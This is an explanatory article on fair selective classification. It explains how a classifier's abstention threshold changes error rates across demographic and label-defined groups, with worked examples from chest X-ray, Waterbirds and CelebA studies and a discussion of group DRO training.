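# Fair selective classification: using abstention to even out errors between demographic groups

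## How a classifier abstains and how group errors are measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels, such as "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application, or "normal" or "abnormal" for an X-ray. A selective classifier can also abstain, or decline to assign a label, usually because its confidence is low. The case then typically goes to a person. Abstention, sometimes called rejection, usually lowers the error rate on the remaining cases because they tend to be easier, but some groups may benefit less than others. Researchers in fair selective classification study how abstention affects different demographic groups and how to design it to shrink the gaps in error rates between them.

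Chest X-rays are a good example because hospitals have more of them than their radiologists can read. The United Kingdom is about 30% short of the radiologists it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which software reports the X-rays it classifies as normal and passes the rest to radiologists. British rules currently forbid this because a human must sign every report. For breast screening, the Berlin company Vara announced in September 2026 that it had received a European Union certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Nash and colleagues also warn that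 some studies have found that such software misses more abnormalities in patients from ethnic minorities.

Those systems can issue only the label "normal" on their own, but most of the research concerns classifiers that can issue any label. The example used here is a model that checks a chest X-ray for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and answers yes, answers no, or passes the image to a radiologist. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses this task as one of its tests, and the notation below mostly follows that paper.

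### Confidence, coverage and selective error

Write x for the case, y for its true label, ŷ(x) for the model's prediction and c(x) for the model's confidence in that prediction. The confidence threshold τ is a number that someone sets in advance. The selective classifier then works as follows:

predict ŷ(x) if c(x) ≥ τ; abstain if c(x) < τ

The simplest confidence score is the probability p that the model gives to its own prediction. Jones and colleagues use ½ log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = ½ and grows without limit as p approaches 1. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at p = ½. For a single yes-or-no question, all three scores rank cases in the same order of confidence, so with matching thresholds they produce the same abstentions. When a model answers several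 questions at once, the designer has more to decide. For example, Aperstein and colleagues' model checks for four conditions, and under their entropy rule it passes an image to an expert only when its predictions for all four are uncertain.

Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model predicts, and selective error is the error rate among those cases (the vertical bar reads "given that"):

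coverage = P( c(x) ≥ τ )

selective error = P( ŷ(x) ≠ y | c(x) ≥ τ )

Selective accuracy is one minus selective error. At full coverage, where the model predicts on everything, both reduce to the ordinary error rate and accuracy. To get the figures for one group g, add the group to the condition:

group coverage = P( c(x) ≥ τ | g )

group selective error = P( ŷ(x) ≠ y | c(x) ≥ τ, g )

A limit on average error does not limit the error in any particular group. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) tests an agent that either diagnoses a patient with abdominal trouble or hands the patient over. Summed across diseases, its results show that the agent decided 288 of 367 cases and got 47 of them wrong, for a coverage of 78% and a selective error of 16%. Among patients with appendicitis, it decided 85 of 89 cases and got three wrong. Among patients with diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, it decided 18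 of 26 and got nine wrong. It diagnosed ten of the 17 patients with nonspecific abdominal pain, all incorrectly. These groups are diseases, not demographic groups, and some are tiny, but the same arithmetic applies to demographic groups.

### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold go? The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the standard answer in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs d. Let e(x) be the chance that the model's best guess on case x is wrong. Then:

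abstain if e(x) > d; otherwise predict the most likely label

With d = 0.2, the model answers "effusion" when the probability of an effusion is above 0.8, answers "no effusion" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. In general, the model answers when its confidence exceeds 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Values of d above one half are pointless for a yes-or-no question, because the more likely answer is never wrong more than half the time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) accordingly describes a literature that takes d between 0 and ½.

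The rule is optimal because the total loss is a sum over cases, and the model's decision on one case does not change the loss on another. Predicting on a case x has an expected loss of e(x), and abstaining always has a loss of d. Choosing the option with the smaller expected loss on every case therefore gives the lowest expected total loss that any rule with the same information could achieve.

Choosing d is hard, though, because it means deciding how many missed effusions an hour of a radiologist's time is worth. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the rule can be used without choosing d. A hospital can instead set the highest selective error it will tolerate and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective error. In both cases the best strategy is to rank cases by their chance of error and abstain on those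 above a cutoff, possibly with a coin toss for cases exactly at the cutoff. In practice engineers often start from coverage. To decide 80% of cases, they usually set the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on data held back from training, as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A model that reports 95% confidence on cases it gets right 70% of the time will keep cases it should have passed on. If that overconfidence is concentrated in one group, so are the extra mistakes, even though the rule makes no mention of groups. And correct probabilities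 would not settle the matter either, because the rule minimises total cost and places no limit on the gap between groups. (Some researchers respond by giving each group its own threshold.)

### Moving the threshold

To show the effect of moving the threshold, the table lists ten invented X-rays in order of the model's confidence, from highest to lowest. Confidence here is the probability that the model gives to its prediction. The last two columns give coverage and selective accuracy if the model decides every case down to that row and abstains on the rest.

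| Case | Group | Probability of effusion | Prediction | Confidence | Effusion present | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.98 | yes | 0.98 | yes | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | B | 0.04 | no | 0.96 | no | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | A | 0.06 | no | 0.94 | no | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | A | 0.91 | yes | 0.91 | yes | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | B | 0.12 | no | 0.88 | yes | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | A | 0.15 | no | 0.85 | no | 60% | 83% |
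| 7 | B | 0.79 | yes | 0.79 | yes | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | B | 0.30 | no | 0.70 | no | 80% | 88% |
| 9 | A | 0.62 | yes | 0.62 | no | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | B | 0.55 | yes | 0.55 | no | 100% | 70% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the accuracy-coverage curve. At full coverage, the model gets seven of ten cases right. A threshold of 0.65 removes cases 9 and 10, both mistakes, and accuracy rises to 88%. A threshold of 0.80 also removes two correct answers, and accuracy falls to 83% because case 5, a mistake made with high confidence, remains until the threshold passes 0.88. Jones and colleagues describe this using the margin, which is the confidence with a plus sign when the prediction is right and a minus sign when it is wrong, so case 5 has a margin of −0.88. Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins nearest zero first, so mistakes with large negative margins are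 removed last.

Researchers often summarize the curve by averaging selective error over all coverage levels, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve. For these ten cases it is about 0.12. Lower is better, and the value depends on both how many mistakes the classifier makes and how well the confidence score ranks them below correct predictions.

Chow's rule is optimal in the sense that it gives the lowest average cost over many cases, but only if the model's probabilities are right. Another threshold can easily do better on just ten cases, as the table illustrates. With d = 0.2, the rule sets the threshold at 0.80. According to the model's probabilities, the expected cost is then 1.28, compared with 1.39 at a threshold of 0.65 and 1.82 with no abstention. The actual costs were 1.8, 1.4 and 3, so the 0.65 threshold did best.

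The same trade appears in real X-rays. Schalekamp and colleagues, in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran a commercial system on 1,670 images from two Dutch hospitals. At the vendor's default setting it called 753 of them normal, or 45%, and 442 of those really were normal by the study's reference standard. At a more conservative setting it called 314 normal, or 19%, of which 254 were. So the share of its "normal" reports that were wrong fell from 41% to 19%, and radiologists got back more than half of the images that the software would otherwise have cleared. (What counts as wrong depends on what counts as normal, and Nash and colleagues note that studies do not agree on that.)

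A coverage figure means little without an error rate. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies in which coverage, the share of X-rays that software sorted alone, ran from 15.0% to 99.8%. The system with 99.8% coverage caught two thirds of the abnormal images, while the one with 15.0% coverage caught 99.6% of them. These were different systems with different patients, so the results don't show how one system's error changes with coverage.

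Among the ten invented cases, group A's selective error is 20% at full coverage and zero at both higher thresholds. Group B's falls from 40% to 25% and then rises to 50%. Experiments on real data have also found that abstention can widen gaps between groups. At full coverage, the model gives wrong answers to two of the five people in group B. At a threshold of 0.80 it gives only one wrong answer, but the selective error is higher because the model decides only two cases in that group. Whether group B is better off depends on what happens to the three people on whom the model abstains, which selective error does not measure.

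### Four fairness criteria

Researchers defined fairness between groups in several ways before applying any of these definitions to abstention. Ferrara (2026) sets out the three main families of definitions in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Here, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction, R is the model's score (its estimated probability of a positive label), G is the group, and a and b are any two groups.

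Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P( Ŷ = 1 | G = a ) = P( Ŷ = 1 | G = b )

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among people who have an effusion, the model must flag the same share in each group, and likewise among people who do not:

P( Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a ) = P( Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b ), for y = 0 and y = 1

Sufficiency requires that, once the score is known, the group carries no further information about the true label:

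P( Y = 1 | R = r, G = a ) = P( Y = 1 | R = r, G = b ), for every score r

Calibration by group is stricter, since the score must also be correct as a probability:

P( Y = 1 | R = r, G = g ) = r, for every score r and group g

If cases with a score of 0.7 turn out positive 60% of the time in both groups, sufficiency holds and calibration fails.

These criteria conflict. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have an effusion, and in both groups the model flags 80% of the people who have one and 10% of the people who do not. Equalised odds holds exactly, but a flag is right 77% of the time in group A and 47% of the time in group B, so sufficiency fails. According to Ferrara, two teams independently proved that when base rates (the share of each group that is truly positive) differ, equalised odds and sufficiency cannot both hold except in special cases. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) adds that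 with unequal base rates, equalised odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which would make the predictions useless.

### The same criteria on decided cases only

When a model can abstain, researchers usually compute each criterion only on the cases it decided. Formally, this just adds one more condition to each probability, but it changes what meeting the criterion guarantees.

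For demographic parity, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, compare P( Ŷ = 1 | G = g, decided ) across groups. Suppose a model decides 90% of loan applications in one group and 50% in the other, and approves 30% of those it decides in each group. The criterion holds, but the model approves 27 of every 100 applicants in the first group and 15 in the second. The final approval rates also depend on whoever handles the applications the model abstained on.

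Equalised odds is sensitive to which true positives remain after the model abstains. In the table, group B has two people with an effusion. The model misses one (case 5) and finds the other (case 7). If the threshold is raised to 0.80, case 7 goes to a radiologist, and the miss rate in group B rises from 50% to 100% even though the model makes no new mistakes.

Calibration by group is the most robust of the four to abstention. If the decision to abstain depends only on the score and the group, a score of 0.9 means the same thing for the remaining cases as it did before, so calibration and sufficiency in the score are both preserved. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, does change, because abstention removes the doubtful positives. If the model abstains based on some other signal, such as a separate estimate of its uncertainty, even calibration can fail.

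Abstention also changes the base rates among the decided cases, which can avoid the conflict above among those cases. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) start from scores that are calibrated by group and abstain on cases so that the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups. Any single cutoff then gives both groups the same precision, false positive rate, false negative rate and reliability of negative predictions. One drawback is that the model sometimes abstains on cases it was fairly sure about. Another is that the equality covers only the cases the model decides, so the conflict still applies to the whole process once someone has decided the rest.

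### What a method might equalise

A designer who wants abstention to be fair must therefore choose which quantity to compare between groups. Here are five candidates, calculated for the ten X-rays with no abstention and with the threshold at 0.65.

| Quantity | Group A, no abstention | Group B, no abstention | Group A, threshold 0.65 | Group B, threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
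| Selective error | 20% | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Precision | 67% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive rate | 60% | 40% | 50% | 25% |

The only change is that the model now abstains on one false alarm in each group. Coverage stays equal and the gap in precision disappears. The gap in false negatives stays the same, and the gaps in selective error and positive rate both grow from 20 points to 25. Whether this threshold is fair therefore depends on the measure. On real data, the results also depend on the measure. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), abstention lowered error and often brought models closer to equalised odds but did not improve demographic parity.

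These goals matter to different people. A patient with an undetected effusion cares about false negatives, while a healthy patient sent for unnecessary tests cares about precision. For loans or jobs, where people want a positive prediction, the positive rate may matter most. Coverage differs from the other measures because it is not obvious whether higher or lower is better. Lower coverage means more waiting but also more human attention, and Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that one might lower it for a disadvantaged group so that people review more of that group's cases. They warn that this works only if those people decide accurately and fairly.

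## Experiments in which abstention widened the gap between groups

Jones and colleagues compared selective accuracy between groups and found that abstention mostly did not raise the worst group's accuracy faster than the average. They presented their paper in 2021 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and later researchers on fair abstention often start from it. A faster rise seemed likely because abstention raises average accuracy, so it must remove wrong predictions more often than right ones, and the worst-served group has the most wrong predictions to remove. The team explained on the Stanford AI Lab blog that the worst group's accuracy should rise faster than the average if the confidence score is unbiased.

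### Five tasks with a misleading shortcut

The team chose tasks with a spurious correlation, meaning that some feature of the input usually goes with the label but doesn't determine it. For example, doctors often treat pleural effusion by putting a drain in the chest, so many X-rays with an effusion also show a drain, and most X-rays without one show no drain. A model can score well by detecting the drain, but it will then tend to miss patients who have an effusion and no drain yet, who most need the diagnosis.

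| Dataset | What the model predicts | Feature that tends to go with the label |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion on a chest X-ray | A chest drain |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of a demographic identity |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" |

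Each group is one combination of a true label and a feature. CelebA therefore has four groups (blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women), and MultiNLI has six because it has three labels. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had already grouped CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Some of the groups are tiny. Blond men appear in 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, and waterbirds on land appear in 56 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds.

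Two of the datasets are partly artificial. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Jones and colleagues made CheXpert-device by selecting X-rays from a larger collection so that drains and effusions appeared together even more often than usual. These experiments are good evidence of what abstention does when a shortcut is strong, but they don't show how often strong shortcuts occur in real deployments.

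For each task, the team trained a standard neural network in the usual way, by minimising its average loss over all training examples. They then applied the same confidence threshold to everyone.

### What happened to the worst group

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. Accuracy for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, followed one of three patterns.

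On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, it gained no more than ten points before coverage became so low that the figures were noisy.

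On MultiNLI, abstention improved the worst group's accuracy but widened the gap between it and the next-worst group. As coverage fell from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose steadily from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The gap grew from 12 points to 20, and the worst group's error rate went from about one and a half times the next-worst group's to five times. The worst group didn't reach 80% accuracy until coverage was very low.

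Because the probability a network gives to its own answer is a crude measure of certainty, Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It had the same problem. Both scores were too high on wrong answers, disproportionately in the worst-performing groups.

### Two yardsticks for even-handed abstention

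The raw gap is a poor guide to whether the abstention rule itself favours anyone. Gaps between large groups have to shrink as average accuracy nears 100%, so a rule could narrow the gap and still give most of its benefit to the group that was already ahead. Jones and colleagues needed to know what an even-handed rule would have done with the same predictions. Their main answer is the group-agnostic reference, which works like this:

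1. Count the right and wrong predictions over everyone at full coverage.
2. Raise the threshold to τ and count the right and wrong predictions that remain.
3. Go back to the full-coverage predictions and keep the same numbers of right and wrong ones, drawing each at random without looking at groups.
4. Work out each group's accuracy among the predictions kept.

The reference has the same coverage and the same average accuracy as the real classifier. Only the distribution over groups differs. Let a be the share of all right predictions that survive at τ, and b the share of all wrong ones. On average, then:

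reference accuracy of group g = a × right(g) / ( a × right(g) + b × wrong(g) )

where right(g) and wrong(g) are the group's counts at full coverage.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. At full coverage the model is right about 933 people in group A and 691 in group B. After the threshold goes up, it keeps 691 right and 6 wrong predictions in group A, and 309 right and 67 wrong in group B. Overall it keeps 1,000 of 1,624 right predictions (62%) and 73 of 376 wrong ones (19%). Applying those two shares to group B gives about 426 right and 60 wrong, an accuracy of 88%, compared with its actual accuracy of 82%.

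The other comparison is the Robin Hood reference, which lowers accuracy for the best-served groups and raises it for the worst-served. It keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions, but chooses which ones to keep so that the groups' accuracies are as close as possible. In this example, it can make them almost equal by keeping 500 right and 36 or 37 wrong predictions in each group.

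| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| After abstention | 99% | 82% | 17 points |
| Group-agnostic reference | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| Robin Hood reference | 93% | 93% | 0 points |

Both references are only for comparison and can't be deployed, because they require knowing which predictions are wrong. The example also shows that "magnifying disparities" can mean two different things. Here abstention narrowed the gap and improved group B's accuracy, but group B gained less than it would have from a rule that ignored groups.

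The comparison is easier using odds, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of incorrect ones. The formula above implies that a group does better than its reference exactly when abstention multiplies its odds by more than it multiplies the overall odds. In the example, abstention multiplies the overall odds by 3.2 but group B's by only 2.1. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage to 50% multiplied the worst group's odds by 1.6 and the next-worst group's by 5.7.

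Jones and colleagues found that, with standard training, the worst group consistently fell short of the group-agnostic reference, and so fell even further short of the Robin Hood reference.

The shortfall also appears in newer models not trained on these datasets. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models on Waterbirds that classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. They ran each model with two sets of descriptions. In five of the six combinations, the worst group's error exceeded the group-agnostic reference by more than sampling error would explain. For OpenAI's CLIP, using the names of 200 bird species, the worst group's error at about 80% coverage was 28.1%, against a reference of 22.7%.

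Sahoo and colleagues also looked for the cause by pasting the same bird onto different backgrounds. Swapping land for water, or the reverse, changed CLIP's confidence 1.67 times as much as swapping one scene for another of the same type. For SigLIP, a similar model from Google, the ratio was 1.39, which did not meet the standard the team had set for a clear effect. The confidence score therefore partly measures whether the bird and the background go together, which puts a landbird on water at a disadvantage. However, pasted images can have oddities of their own.

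### Why accuracy can fall as the threshold rises

To explain the three patterns, Jones and colleagues studied each group's margins. Right answers have positive margins and wrong ones negative, so a threshold of τ removes everything between −τ and τ. What is left is a tail of confident right answers and a tail of confident wrong ones. If F(m) is the share of the group with a margin of m or less, and no margins fall exactly on the threshold, then:

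selective accuracy at τ = ( 1 − F(τ) ) / ( 1 − F(τ) + F(−τ) )

Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of one. The table shows the threshold's effect when the mean is 1 and when it is −0.25.

| Threshold | Coverage, mean 1 | Accuracy, mean 1 | Coverage, mean −0.25 | Accuracy, mean −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% | 63% | 36% |
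| 1 | 52% | 96% | 33% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 98% | 15% | 27% |

At a threshold of 1, a group with a mean margin of 1 has half of its members above 1 and only 2.3% below −1, so abstention raises its accuracy to 0.500 / 0.523, or 96%. A group with a mean margin of −0.25 has 10.6% of its members above 1 and 22.7% below −1, so the same threshold lowers its accuracy to 32%.

Whether abstention raises or lowers accuracy depends on whether accuracy at full coverage is above or below 50%. Raising the threshold slightly from zero removes right answers just above zero and wrong answers just below it, in equal numbers because the curve is continuous. This removes a larger share of whichever kind of answer is less common, so accuracy rises if most answers are right and falls if most are wrong.

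That only covers the first step. Whether accuracy keeps moving in the same direction depends on the shape of the distribution, and this is where the paper's main theorem comes in. It uses a property called left-log-concavity: to the left of the mean, the logarithm of F has to be concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. In plain words, the further out one goes in the left tail, the faster the tail thins relative to what remains beyond that point. Extremely confident mistakes have to become rare quickly. The theorem then says that for a symmetric, left-log-concave distribution of margins:

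- if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, raising the threshold never lowers it;
- if accuracy at full coverage is below 50%, raising the threshold never raises it.

Normal distributions and many other standard distributions have the property. Conversely, if a symmetric distribution lacks the property, some shift to the left or right will make the 50% rule fail.

With a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, abstaining more can lower accuracy. When it is centred at 1, accuracy rises from 75% at full coverage to 77% at a threshold of 1, then falls to 71% at a threshold of 2 and 60% at a threshold of 5. Far into the tails, confident mistakes are almost as common as confident right answers, and abstaining on the doubtful cases mostly discards right answers.

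Real margins are rarely symmetric. Jones and colleagues extended the theorem to one family of skewed distributions, where it still holds if the skew reinforces the original trend. An already rising curve keeps rising if the skew adds more confident right answers, and a falling one keeps falling if it adds more confident mistakes. If the skew works against the trend, the trend is not guaranteed to continue.

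The CelebA and MultiNLI results fit this prediction. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got between 25% and 48% accuracy on the worst group with standard training, depending on the settings, which is below 50%. MultiNLI's worst group started at 65% and improved, as expected. Waterbirds fits less well, because Sagawa and colleagues' best standard model got 64% on the worst group, yet Jones and colleagues saw that group's accuracy rise at some thresholds and fall at others. A group can be above 50% and still have enough confident mistakes to break the assumptions.

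Sahoo and colleagues' results offer another check, since they ran the same models on the same birds with better and worse descriptions. These are the figures for CLIP:

| Target coverage | Overall error, species names | Worst-group error, species names | Overall error, "waterbird" or "landbird" | Worst-group error, "waterbird" or "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.6% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 57.2% |
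| 80% | 9.8% | 28.1% | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 6.9% | 24.0% | 24.6% | 60.8% |

With species names, the worst group is wrong less than half the time, and abstention lowers its error rate. Abstention raises the worst group's error rate with the two-word vocabulary, where that group is wrong more than half the time, even though overall error falls. The other two models show the same pattern.

The results also depend on the choice of confidence score. The figures above use the difference between the model's scores for the two labels. When Sahoo and colleagues used only the winning label's score, the worst group's error under the two-word vocabulary fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.4%, even though it started above half. The theorem probably doesn't apply to that score, because the score measures how well the image matches any description at all and needn't be close to zero when the two labels are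 nearly tied. But using it raised overall error on Waterbirds, and raised the worst group's error by 5.4 to 6.6 points on another image collection, NICO++.

### When the worst group can keep up

A group above the 50% line can gain from abstention and still fall behind the group-agnostic reference, as group B did. Jones and colleagues worked out what it would take to avoid that. Suppose the worst group and everyone else are both above 50% at full coverage, with the worst group lower. If the worst group is to match or beat its reference at every threshold, then this must hold:

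f_worst(0) / error_worst ≥ f_others(0) / error_others

Here f(0) is the height of the margin distribution at zero, and the error is the error rate at full coverage. Each side measures how fast a group's mistakes start to disappear, as a share of all its mistakes, when the threshold rises from zero. So the worst group needs a larger share of its mistakes to have margins close to zero than other people do, and just having more mistakes isn't enough.

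The counts for groups A and B came from normal distributions with a variance of 1 and means of 1.5 and 0.5, and the threshold was 1. The ratio is 1.94 for group A and 1.14 for group B, so the condition fails. As a result, abstaining at this threshold removed a larger share of group A's mistakes (61 of 67, or 91%) than of group B's (242 of 309, or 78%).

This result isn't an accident of the numbers chosen. Jones and colleagues proved that if the two distributions have the same log-concave shape (the normal is one) and differ only in that the worst group's is shifted towards zero, the worst group can't beat the reference at any threshold. Its lower average margin gives more of its mistakes large negative margins. If the distributions also differ in width, the worst group can match the reference only if its margins are less spread out than everyone else's, and even then it may not.

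This result is discouraging for designers because it means that a gap at full coverage tends to persist under abstention even when no one treats the groups differently. It also suggests intervening before abstention starts.

### Training on the worst group's loss

If trouble comes from unequal accuracy at full coverage, one remedy is to train a model with more equal accuracy and only then let it abstain. Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, the training method that Sagawa and colleagues had studied. Standard training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Group DRO looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

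minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of ( average loss in group g )

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a training example, raises the weight of that example's group by more if the loss was high, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then updates the model, taking a bigger step if the group's weight is high. Groups on which the model performs badly gradually influence the training more.

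There's a catch with large neural networks. They can fit their training examples perfectly, and then every group's training loss is close to zero and group DRO has nothing left to fix. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% accuracy in the worst group with standard training and 41.1% with group DRO when both ran until they fitted the data. Group DRO paid off only when they kept the network from fitting perfectly, by penalising large weights much more heavily than usual or by stopping the training early. Their best models at full coverage did as follows:

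| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. Group DRO (last row) raised it to about 78% while answering every case, though it lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. The two results come from different papers, but they suggest that abstention is not the better tool for closing this gap.

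Abstention worked much better for models trained with group DRO. Jones and colleagues report that it improved accuracy for every group, and the Stanford AI Lab post adds that groups improved at roughly the same rate when they had the same accuracy at full coverage. But group DRO doesn't always make accuracy equal. On MultiNLI, the worst group was still almost four points below the average.

In theory, abstention can create a gap even between groups with equal accuracy at full coverage. If one group's margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, both groups start at 84% accuracy. At a threshold of 1, the first reaches 96% and the second 91%, because the second group's mistakes are more spread out. The second group also keeps 76% coverage, against 52% for the first. The experiments suggest that such differences were modest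 in the models the team trained, but someone building a new system would have to check.

The bigger practical problem is that group DRO requires a group label for every training example. For chest X-rays, somebody has to think of drains as a possible problem and then record which images show one. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, show that group DRO gives no direct control over a group missing from the list of groups. They prove that there is always at least one group such that, if it is omitted, either standard training already does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution does worse than standard training on the omitted group.

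*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to need fewer group labels. It splits the training examples into two halves by how clearly each example resembles its own class, and trains the model to do well on both. The less typical half tends to contain more examples where the shortcut fails. Among methods with the same access to group labels, ProME raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%. It still uses group labels on the validation data, the examples held back for tuning and choosing the model.

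Gourabathina and colleagues point out that this is common, and that several supposedly label-free methods use group labels to choose their settings. Their own method takes a trained model, finds the directions in its internal features where its errors concentrate, and corrects the predictions only along those directions. Without any group labels, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. The gain over standard training was 6.1 points on one set of intensive care records but only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients. These accuracies are all at full coverage, so they don't show whether abstention would then treat the groups evenly.

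### Groups that depend on the true label

The groups "blond men" and "patients with an effusion and no drain" are defined partly by the answer the model is trying to predict (blond hair or an effusion), so they are not demographic groups in the usual sense. This changes what we can learn from the experiments about fairness between, say, men and women.

Accuracy among blond men is the true positive rate for men, and accuracy among dark-haired men is one minus their false positive rate. Equal accuracy across all four CelebA groups would therefore give equalised odds on the decided cases, so the experiments bear on a recognised fairness criterion. Equal accuracy is stricter than equalised odds, because it would also have to be the same for blond and dark-haired people. But a low true positive rate for men is compatible with high accuracy for men overall. If 2% of men are blond, and the model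 is right about 48% of them and 99% of the rest, it is right about 98% of men. Overall accuracy could easily be higher for men than for women even if blond men have the lowest accuracy of the four groups.

Ordinary demographic groups are also much less likely to show the most alarming pattern, where accuracy falls as the model abstains more. This mainly happens when accuracy is below 50%. On a yes-or-no task, a model that is wrong about most women would do better by reversing all its answers for women, and few models are that bad. But a model can easily be wrong about most people in a group who share the same true label. For example, it can misclassify most blond men by labeling nearly every man as dark-haired.

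Nor does a model have to be badly built for this to happen. Imagine 1,000 patients without a chest drain and a model whose probabilities are exactly right for them:

| Probability of effusion | Patients | With an effusion | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 16 | no | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 45 | no | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | yes | 0.80 |

At full coverage, the model correctly classifies 93% of patients without a drain and detects 40 of their 101 effusions. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, it is correct for 97% of the patients it classifies and detects 40 of the 56 effusions among them. With a threshold of 0.90, it classifies only the 800 patients at the top of the table, and it is correct for 98% of them but detects none of their 16 effusions. Overall accuracy for patients without a drain therefore rises at each step, while accuracy for those who have an effusion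 goes from 40% to 71% to zero.

In general, if the probabilities are right within a demographic group, raising the threshold cannot lower that group's selective accuracy, because the remaining cases have a higher chance of being right. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* uses a related result to train models so that abstention improves accuracy for every group. This guarantee does not hold for groups defined partly by the true label. Everyone in the group "effusion, no drain" has an effusion, so a probability of 0.02 is badly wrong for each of them, even if it was accurate across the 800 patients who received it.

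The shortfall against the group-agnostic reference carries over better, because that analysis doesn't require groups to depend on the label. It applies to men and women, or to two ethnic groups, whenever their margins have the right shapes. Whether they do has to be tested, and Sahoo and colleagues' second dataset, NICO++, is a reason for caution. It has photographs of 60 kinds of objects in six contexts, such as grass, rock and dim light, and the groups are the contexts alone. The worst context showed no clear excess over the reference with any of the three models. That may be because the groups didn't depend on the label, or because the contexts weren't as misleading as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Sahoo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about people from either dataset.

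Label-dependent groups also limit the possible remedies once a model is in use. A hospital may know a patient's sex and can see whether there is a drain, but it can't know that the patient belongs to the group "effusion, no drain" without the diagnosis, so it can't give that group its own threshold. Group DRO avoids this because it uses the groups only during training, when the true labels are available.

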